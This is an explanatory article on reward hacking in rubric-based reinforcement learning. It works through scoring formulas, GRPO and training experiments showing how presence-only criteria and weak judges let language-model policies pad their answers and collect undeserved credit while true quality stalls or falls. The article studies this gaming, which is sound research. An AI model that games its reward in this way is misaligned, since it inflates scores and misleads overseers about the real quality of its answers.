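# Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning, and why criteria that only check for presence produce longer answers

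## How a rubric is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model in training is called the policy, and the version that enters this stage is called the base model. In mathematics and programming, the grading can be exact because a program can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against tests. Most requests can't be checked this way. If a parent asks about a child's rash, there is no answer key, because many different replies could be good, and each would have to be correct, complete enough, safe and readable.

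Rubric-based reinforcement learning computes the reward using a second language model, the training judge, and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the sum of those criteria's weights. Most are presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a format. Avoidance criteria, which an answer meets only by being free of something undesirable, are rarer. Policies trained this way score higher on their rubrics, but they also write longer answers with more claims, and other judges often rate those answers below the base model's. The judge, the criteria and the method of adding up the weights could each be responsible, and researchers ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 to try to separate their effects.

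### Learned reward models and answer length

Long answers were a problem before anyone trained on rubrics. The older method for open-ended tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter language models with this method on three sets of comparisons. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, the gain in reward was only 2% of the overall gain. The figure was 27% on a dialogue set and 53% on technical questions, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

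Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for coming close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred its answers to the starting model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the full reward model. Singhal and colleagues note that the simulated annotators may themselves have favoured longer answers. Fixes such as a length penalty usually shortened the answers, but never to the starting model's length, and several of them stopped the reward from rising at all.

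Rubrics seemed to avoid this problem. A list of medical criteria contains no term for length, and anyone can see which items earned an answer its score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this legibility as a main reason for using rubrics, along with the control they offer over what the reward covers.

### Where the criteria come from

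*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the approach its standard form. The researchers took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each, with access to a reference answer. The prompt asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and the rubrics averaged 7.5. Each criterion was labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. On a medical benchmark, the best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also note that the older exact check is a special case of their method, equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion, of weight one, that a program can verify.

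*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which appeared in the same month, uses a related method that applies yes-or-no checklists to 130,000 everyday instructions. A large judge model scores each item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples. Where code can check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, a small program also scores it. The weighted average of these scores determines which of two answers is preferred, and the policy learns from those pairs. In early trials, some policies wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers responded by adding an avoidance criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight. It required, among other things, that the response contain no excessive or off-topic material.

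Two collections appear in nearly all the later experiments. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). The HealthBench Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one criterion that physicians agreed on, and another subset contains 1,000 conversations that are especially hard for current models. HealthBench began as a test, but researchers also train on it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 4,500 of its prompts for training and keeps 500 for evaluation.

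*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a training set that pairs about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics. Medicine and science make up 27% each, and instruction following, writing and chat make up the rest. Medical and writing questions have more than 30 criteria on average, four times as many as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Several strong models each draft criteria with a sample answer in view, and one model merges the drafts. The last step is to identify what lifts two of the best-scoring answers from excellent to exceptional and add those features as criteria. This is meant to keep strong models from reaching full marks, and it does, since even a model as large as Qwen3-235B averages only about 0.6. But this step can only add criteria, and they come from what very good answers happen to do. In both *RubricHub* and *Rubrics as Rewards*, most of the weight is on criteria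 that check whether something is present.

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on this material, and it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Results like this explain the method's popularity, but they are rubric scores, the same kind of quantity that the training raises.

### Scoring an answer by hand

Suppose someone writes, "I burned my forearm on an oven tray. It is red and has a small blister. What should I do?" An invented rubric in the HealthBench style could look like this.

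| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | presence | +10 |
| Names signs that call for medical care, such as spreading redness or fever | presence | +6 |
| Suggests an over-the-counter painkiller | presence | +4 |
| Recommends ice, butter or toothpaste on the burn | avoidance | −6 |
| Tells the reader to burst the blister | avoidance | −4 |

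The answer to be scored is "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, then put ice on it. Ibuprofen will help with the pain."

The judge first gives a verdict on each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), it receives all the criteria in one call and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each. A criterion with several parts is met only if every part holds, unless the parts are examples introduced by a phrase like "such as". For an item with negative weight, the judge returns true if the fault is present, even though the fault makes the answer worse. Here it would return true for the water, the painkiller and the ice, and false for the warning signs and the blister.

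Researchers use two formulas to turn these verdicts into a number. Write w for a criterion's weight and g for its verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. Mahmoud and colleagues divide by the total absolute weight and give credit for each fault the answer avoids:

R = [ sum of w·g over positive items + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative items ] / sum of |w| over all items

The burn answer earns 10 + 4 for what it contains and 4 for leaving the blister alone, out of 30, which makes 0.60. In the HealthBench form, penalties subtract and only the positive weights stand in the denominator:

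R = sum of w·g over all items / sum of w over positive items

That gives (10 + 4 − 6) / 20, or 0.40.

The two formulas differ most clearly on an empty answer, which contains nothing good and commits no fault. The first formula gives it 10/30, or 0.33, because it credits avoiding faults, while the second gives it zero. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers both ways. Under the second formula, which is the HealthBench form, their base model scored 0.212 and their final policy 0.308. With credit for avoidance, the scores were 0.474 and 0.539. That makes the improvement about a third smaller, so a HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

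A criterion with a negative weight can still reward the presence of content. Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce a rubric for a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. It gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 if the answer fails to direct the user to emergency help. An answer can avoid that deduction only by including the direction, so an empty answer would score −10/25, or −0.40. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues describe the medical pitfalls as positively worded items that reward avoidance, but their prompt for generating medical rubrics asks for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", with a weight of −1 or −2. A penalty for not mentioning something works as a presence criterion, so counting minus signs overstates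 how much a rubric discourages.

Conversely, an avoidance criterion can carry a positive weight if it is worded negatively, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", an item from the RubricHub-based data of Mahmoud and colleagues. Because all weights in their training data are positive, the two formulas give the same result, and an empty answer earns credit for every such item.

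### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Both formulas use additive aggregation, which scores each criterion separately and takes the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation, and in their runs they set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an Essential item, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for a Pitfall. Their alternative, implicit aggregation, shows the judge the whole rubric with its labels and asks for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. No formula then sets how much each criterion counts, so the judge may give the burn answer a 3 if it treats the ice as a serious error, or a 7 if it treats the ice as a minor one.

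Implicit aggregation did best overall in their tests, but its single rating does not show which criterion an answer lost points on. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. Most later work still used fixed weighted sums.

Because the reward is a sum, points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another. If the burn answer still recommends ice but adds the warning signs, its score rises to 14/20. An answer that mentions water and a painkiller and never brings up ice gets the same score, though someone with a burn would be unlikely to consider the two equally good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this compensation between criteria as the method's main weakness.

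### From scores to training: GRPO

A score of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the score alone does not show whether an answer was good for its prompt. Older algorithms trained an additional network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead compares answers to the same prompt with one another. Most of the rubric experiments use GRPO.

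Each step begins with a prompt, for which the policy writes a group of answers: 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and of Mahmoud and colleagues, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The training judge scores every one. The algorithm then standardises the scores within the group, by the formula that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

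Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and many runs also penalize drift from a reference model, usually the base model.

With four answers to the burn question, the calculation looks like this.

| Answer mentions | HealthBench form | With credit for avoidance | Advantage |
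|---|---|---|---|
| Water, painkiller, ice | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.09 |
| Water | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.65 |
| Water, painkiller | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.22 |
| Water, painkiller, warning signs | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.53 |

The two formulas always give the same advantages, because for any one prompt the score with credit for avoidance is the HealthBench score multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, and standardising removes both. The 0.33 for an empty answer therefore changes the reported score but not the direction of training. Cutting scores off at zero does affect training. Wang and colleagues let rewards go negative, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits them to the range from 0 to 1. With that floor, an answer with one net penalty point and an answer with ten both receive zero, so training does not favour the less harmful one.

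Only score differences within the group affect training, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a design rule that rewards must vary whenever answers differ in quality. Scoring answers relative to their group also means that the best answer in a poor group is reinforced, however poor it is.

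The judge gives the complete answer a single score, and Wang and colleagues stress that this score does not show which decisions produced it. Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer. If the winning answer about the burn also contained two paragraphs on kitchen safety, training would make those paragraphs more likely along with the advice about water.

### The reward as a proxy

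A rubric score is a proxy for the quality of the answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) lists rubrics, learned judges and hand-built checkers among the proxies that replace exact verification nearly everywhere outside mathematics and code. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. The term doesn't imply that the model intends this, since an optimiser will follow an easy route to a higher score if it finds one.

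Reward hacking is hard to see during training because the training curve shows only the proxy reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using a task that has an exact checker. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded checkers. They also scored every answer with the exact checker, without using those scores for training, so they could measure the gap between the proxy and true rewards at each step. With one of the degraded checkers, the policy ended every replication with a lower true reward than a control trained on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

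Medical advice has no exact checker, so experiments with rubrics need other ways to evaluate answers. One is a reference panel, a set of stronger judge models that apply the same rubric but are used only for evaluation. If the panel rejects what the training judge credited, the training judge is probably wrong. Another is a rubric-free judge, which rates or compares answers without seeing the criteria. If it prefers the base model even though the panel confirms the trained model's higher rubric score, the rubric or the way its points are added up may be at fault. Some researchers also keep a separate set of physician-written criteria out of training.

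A longer answer can be a better one. The burn answer that scored 0.40 was too short because it left out the warning signs, and a policy that learned to include them would write longer and better answers. Length inflation is growth in length during training without a matching gain in quality, and neither a word count nor the training reward can establish that it has occurred.

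## Why adding text pays when criteria only check for presence: a worked example

Adding up scores from criteria that only check for presence rewards longer answers, even if the judge makes no mistakes and has no bias toward length. The example below shows how strong this incentive is and what would cancel it. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a patient asks, "My doctor has prescribed iron tablets. What should I know?" The rubric has ten presence criteria, each with a weight of 1. They cover points such as taking the tablets on an empty stomach, keeping them away from children and having a follow-up blood test. A short answer tells the patient to take the tablets on an empty stomach, to take them with orange juice, to expect some constipation, and not to worry about dark stools. Each of these four claims meets one criterion, so the reward is 4/10,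 or 0.40.

A longer answer makes the same four claims and adds six more. If each added claim has a 50% chance of meeting a new criterion, three will do so on average, which raises the expected reward to 0.70. The other three might be true but not on the list, such as a note on iron-rich foods, or false, such as advice to take the tablets with milk, which reduces absorption. No criterion covers either kind, so false claims don't lower the reward.

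Under these rules, extra text can raise the reward but can't lower it. The longer answer scores higher than the short one unless all six added claims miss, which happens one time in 64.

### What GRPO does with the difference

Suppose the policy writes four answers to this prompt, and each meets the expected number of criteria under the assumptions. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the group's mean.

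| Claims | False claims | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | −1.34 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.70 | +1.34 |

The update makes the ten-claim answer more likely, including its sentence about milk, and makes the four-claim answer less likely, although nothing in the shorter answer is wrong. The next group will tend to contain longer answers. Once ten claims are typical, an answer with eight scores below the mean, and training starts to make it less likely.

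GRPO divides reward differences by the spread of rewards within the group, so if all the gaps in the table were ten times smaller, the advantages would be exactly the same. A slightly higher reward for longer answers can therefore drive training, as long as random differences between answers don't obscure it.

Adding text stops raising the reward once every criterion is met. At a 50% success rate, meeting every criterion in this rubric takes 16 claims on average. Real rubrics leave more room to gain reward by adding text. A policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with an accurate judge still met only 42.5% of the presence weight at the end of training. Even when every criterion is met, the policy has no incentive to shorten its answers, because surplus text doesn't change the reward.

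### Adding a criterion against false statements

The obvious fix is to add an avoidance criterion as an eleventh item, "contains no false statement", also with a weight of 1. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with n claims meets this criterion with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 66% for four claims and 35% for ten.

Short answer: (4 + 0.66) / 11 = 0.42

Long answer: (7 + 0.35) / 11 = 0.67

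The long answer is now more likely than not to contain an error, yet its lead has hardly changed. The same happens in the group of four answers above. The two longest each lose a point for their false claim, but the ten-claim answer still has the highest reward (7/11) and the four-claim answer the lowest (5/11).

A heavier weight would eventually reverse the order. With a weight of W on the avoidance criterion, the two answers tie when

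4 + 0.656·W = 7 + 0.349·W

which gives W ≈ 9.8. The longer answer loses only if this one criterion weighs nearly as much as the ten presence criteria together, or almost half the rubric.

Actual rubrics give little weight to checking correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria for 500 of their prompts by what the judge must check, and those that require verifying correctness held 3.6% of the weight. On HealthBench the share was 7.8%. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried something close to the eleventh item by adding two general criteria to every medical rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. With these criteria, the trained policy's answers averaged 8,457 characters, compared with 9,195 without them and 2,432 for the base model.

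### Why a yes-or-no criterion weakens as answers grow

An answer fails the criterion "contains no false statement" at its first false statement, and further false statements don't lower its score on that criterion. A longer answer is more likely to have failed already, so adding another claim is less likely to lower that score.

The deterrent weakens as the answer gains claims. Suppose a policy is, in effect, deciding whether to add one more claim to an answer that has n. The claim brings an expected gain of 0.5 points. It loses W points only if the answer was free of errors and the new claim is false, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ × 0.1. The weight needed to cancel the gain is therefore 5 / 0.9ⁿ. The table assumes a rubric long enough that some criteria are still unmet after twenty claims.

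| Claims already made | Chance of no error so far | Weight needed to deter one more claim | Charge needed per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 7.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 35% | 14.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 12% | 41 | 5 |

The last column shows the alternative of subtracting a fixed penalty for each false claim. An added claim then incurs a tenth of that penalty on average, however long the answer is, so a penalty of 5 always cancels the gain of 0.5. If the reward can't go below zero, though, further errors no longer lower it once it reaches zero.

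The fading also means that expected reward can fall and then rise as claims are added. With a weight of 9, going from four claims to five lowers the expected reward, but going from four to ten raises it. A policy that sometimes writes much longer answers would reach the higher reward, even though small increases in length seem to lower it.

Giving the avoidance criterion enough weight to rule out long answers can also favor an empty answer, which contains no false statement and so receives the criterion's full weight. Once that weight exceeds 11.6, an empty answer has a higher expected reward than the four good claims. A weight between 9.8 and 11.6 makes the four-claim answer score higher in expectation than both an empty answer and one with ten claims. On a longer rubric, however, ruling out an answer with fourteen claims takes a weight of 11.7, which is above the 11.6 limit, so no weight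 works. Penalizing each false claim works over a much wider range. Any penalty between 5 and 10 keeps the four claims that reliably meet criteria and discourages those that meet one only half the time.

An experiment on factual writing came close to testing the half-and-half case. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave half the reward for covering a list of key points and the other half only if the answer contained no unsupported sentence. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and counted the factual claims in each answer.

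| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Coverage only | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Half coverage, half no unsupported sentence | 23.0 | 17.3 |
| No unsupported sentence only | 11.7 | 8.6 |

Rewarding coverage alone roughly doubled the number of claims. Giving half the reward to the yes-or-no term removed most of that growth, but Qwen3-4B still made more claims than its base model, while the Llama model made slightly fewer. This is roughly what one would expect near a break-even point, although two models are too few to confirm the figure. The yes-or-no term alone pushed models towards saying nothing. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for answers that were too short.

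The same arithmetic applies to error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The newer model made more claims per answer. In the iron example, cutting the share of false claims from 10% to 7% while going from ten claims to fourteen would raise the chance of an error-free answer only from 35% to 36%, so a yes-or-no criterion would give almost no credit for the improved accuracy.

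### Assumptions that could break the argument

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by having GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checking each separate fact against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google results. A fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation between facts further apart was close to zero. When they planted a false detail in the opening sentence and let the model continue, the remaining sentences were as accurate as before. Stronger clustering would have helped long answers, because more of the errors would fall in answers that had already failed.

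A constant 10% error rate is harder to defend. As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of true facts in the biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. If the first hundred words were equally reliable in both versions, the text added after them was wrong about twice as often. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well. A higher error rate in the added text makes adding it pay less. If the six added claims about iron were each 20% likely to be false, the break-even weight would drop from 9.8 to 6.2, still more than a third of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no such decline in their medical run. As the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, it made more claims and more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed.

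The 50% chance of meeting a new criterion is the assumption that most favours length. A policy will probably make the most obviously useful points first, so later claims should succeed less often. OpenAI measured something similar by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. On HealthBench, an extra 500 characters was associated with a gain of about 3 points out of 100. Since 500 characters can hold several claims, each claim added far less than the 5 points it adds in the example. If the chance is 10% instead of 50%, the break-even weight falls to about 2, or 16% of the rubric. That makes the repair look much more feasible, but it is still well above the 3.6% weight given to correctness in the rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues. At 3.6%, an added claim would stop raising the expected score only if its chance of meeting a new criterion were below 2%.

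This example also assumes an accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of a reference panel, and GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel refused in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. Undeserved credit increases the reward for each added sentence. Errors on avoidance criteria also matter and are probably harder to prevent. The judge needs to find only one sentence to confirm that an answer mentions a blood test, but it must check every sentence against its background knowledge to confirm that the answer contains nothing false. If it overlooks half of the false statements, the break-even weight rises from 9.8 to 13.9.

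### Length as a stand-in for completeness

A defender of rubrics could object that none of this is a bias. They could argue that longer answers score higher only because they cover more of what the patient needs to know, which is what the rubric is meant to reward.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides evidence for part of this. Lin had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every answer sheet three times against the official scoring standard. They also graded two controls, an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 verdicts. The empty sheet received zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.99.

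Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between +0.60 and +0.74 depending on the judge. The comparison between the two models suggests that the judges were not rewarding length itself. Sonnet's sheets were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, at about 520 characters per answer against 230, but scored almost the same, 0.875 against 0.868. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 with almost no change in length. Lin concludes that the judges credited the criteria an answer covered, and that longer answers to the same question tended to be more complete.

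The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With only two models, a difference in ability could have hidden a modest preference for length. Most answers already scored close to full marks, so a longer one had few criteria left to meet. Lin also graded a fixed set of answers, so no policy was learning from the scores.

Even if Lin is right about the judges, training a policy on their scores would still give it an incentive to write more. A judge is biased toward length if it scores the longer of two answers higher when both cover the same criteria. The policy's incentive depends on which of its own answers to a question score higher, because GRPO compares only those. The judge in the iron example has no length bias, and would give the four-claim answer 0.40 at fifty words or five hundred. But the policy isn't given the rubric, so it can't target the criteria directly. It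 can only make more claims, some of which may match. When the matches raise the score, training reinforces the claims that missed along with those that matched. The correlation between length and score within a question, which Lin warns can mislead anyone measuring bias, is therefore the one that matters for training.

OpenAI's verbosity comparison supports this, because it varies the length of answers from the same models. The gain per 500 characters was 3.9 points on the hard subset of HealthBench but only 0.2 on the Consensus subset, where recent OpenAI models already score around 95 and have almost no room to improve. OpenAI attributes the gains to longer answers having more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found the corresponding pattern during training. When they followed individual prompts across eight checkpoints, answer length rose with the share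 of presence criteria met (correlation +0.53) but had no relation to the share of avoidance criteria met. These findings are still correlations.

Longer answers don't always score higher, however. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, length and score were almost unrelated for the two models examined, with correlations of −0.08 and +0.17. These correlations appear to compare descriptions of different images, so they don't show whether a longer description of the same image would have scored higher. *Health-SCORE* (2026) provides a more direct counterexample. Training on rubric rewards shortened a health model's answers from 683 tokens to 364, and training on human-written rubrics also shortened them, to 425. The original model may have been writing a lot of text that met no criterion. Presence criteria neither reward nor penalise such text, so something else in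 the reward or the training must have favoured the shorter answers.

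## Training with a weak judge: credit for content that is not there

The iron example assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied how a judge's mistakes affect training by training Qwen2.5-7B four times. Two runs used about 12,500 medical questions and two used about 19,800 science questions, all with RubricHub rubrics. In each domain, one run used a weak training judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were identical. The group ran each combination of domain and judge only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance.

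The table gives both judges' full results on the base model's answers, measured against the majority verdict of the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Undeserved credit | Credit wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
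| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

All the percentages are shares of all verdicts. Both judges give undeserved credit more often than they withhold deserved credit, and in science GPT-4o-mini does so more than four times as often. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports the same tendency in another judge, measured against human graders. Undeserved credit matters more here because a policy can learn to collect it, whereas withholding deserved credit mostly slows learning.

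### The exploitation rate

A rising training reward mixes real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the policy every 25 training steps and had it answer 300 test prompts per domain. They then looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject:

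exploitation rate = sum of w·N·J / sum of w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. N and J are otherwise 0.

Take the burn question again, with an invented criterion about covering the burn added to the rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel models that accept it at step 125 |
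|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool running water | 10 | not met | not met | 0 of 3 |
| Signs that call for medical care | 6 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Over-the-counter painkiller | 4 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Cover the burn loosely | 5 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| Leave the blister intact | 4 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |

The new credit is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 points, and the panel unanimously rejects 6 of them, so the exploitation rate is 0.40. The painkiller doesn't count as new credit because the judge had already credited it. Covering the burn counts as new credit but not as incorrect credit, because one panel model accepted it. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the rate a cautious estimate wherever the panel is right.

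### What happened during training

Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting exploitation rates in medicine are close to what the judges' ordinary errors would produce. The base model's answers meet about 29% of the medical rubric weight. Given the error rates above, this implies that roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits on those answers were undeserved, compared with about a sixth of GPT-OSS-120B's. During training, the strong judge's exploitation rate stayed near its starting level, while the weak judge's roughly doubled.

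But a rising rate doesn't prove that undeserved credit is becoming more common. Once a policy stops making real progress, few deserved credits are new, so stray verdicts make up a larger share of the new credits. The rewards are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The panel's score, which counts a criterion only if all three models accept it, rose in the medical run from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In the science run, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then slipped to 0.353. Both runs ended above the base model on the panel's score, so the policy did learn something from the weak judge. Later in training, however, the weak judge's reward rose without a gain in the panel's score.

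Results on HealthBench were similar. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and the grader, GPT-4.1, was on neither side of the comparison. On a fixed set of 1,000 conversations, the medical policy trained under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but their step-by-step scores give about 19%. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

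Larger policies had the same problem. When the group repeated the medical run with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but a similar share of their new credit was undeserved.

### Three kinds of judge error

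The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three kinds of error.

One criterion in the medical data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how a judge could wrongly credit this criterion in each of the three ways.

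| Kind of error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | "A slightly low blood count is common in pregnancy." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes during pregnancy." |

In most errors with compound criteria, as in the one shown here, the criterion asks for two things and the answer gives only one. These errors are the most common kind and make up 32.9% of all cases. In each, the judge breaks the grading prompt's rule that every part must hold. The other compound-criterion errors, 3.1% of all cases, involve lists, as when a criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer names two.

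When the judge treats implied content as stated, it does one of two things about equally often. It infers a claim that the answer never makes, or it credits an answer that makes the main claim but omits a reason or qualification the criterion requires. The second error is hard to distinguish from crediting an answer that meets only half of a compound criterion. Most loose matches are answers on the right broad topic (21.1% of all cases), and the rest substitute a related concept for the required one.

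GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of checking rubrics with a language model, and that training produces more of the same errors instead of new kinds. That seems plausible, though their method may exaggerate the similarity. They prompted GPT-5.4 to omit all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure, which would hide differences between medical and scientific mistakes.

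### Credit that survives deletion

If a judge credits an answer because of what it contains, deleting that content should remove the credit. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) tested this. The paper calls a high score on a criterion "vacuous credit" when the required information or action is entirely missing. In its example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

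Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked correct during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that met a particular criterion and kept the generic statements. The other deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often two judges still gave the edited answer the credit they had given the original.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
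|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, deleting the content a criterion asked for reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. The newer judge did better but still gave credit to more than two-thirds of the answers with that content removed. The result depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted all the relevant content, because any it missed would make the judges look worse than they are.

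A single undeserved award can make GRPO reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers score 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, and 0.15 of the third answer's score is vacuous credit. Its 0.60 is above the group mean of 0.55, so GRPO makes it more likely. Without the vacuous credit it would score 0.45, below the corrected mean of 0.51, and GRPO would make it less likely. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either judge, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

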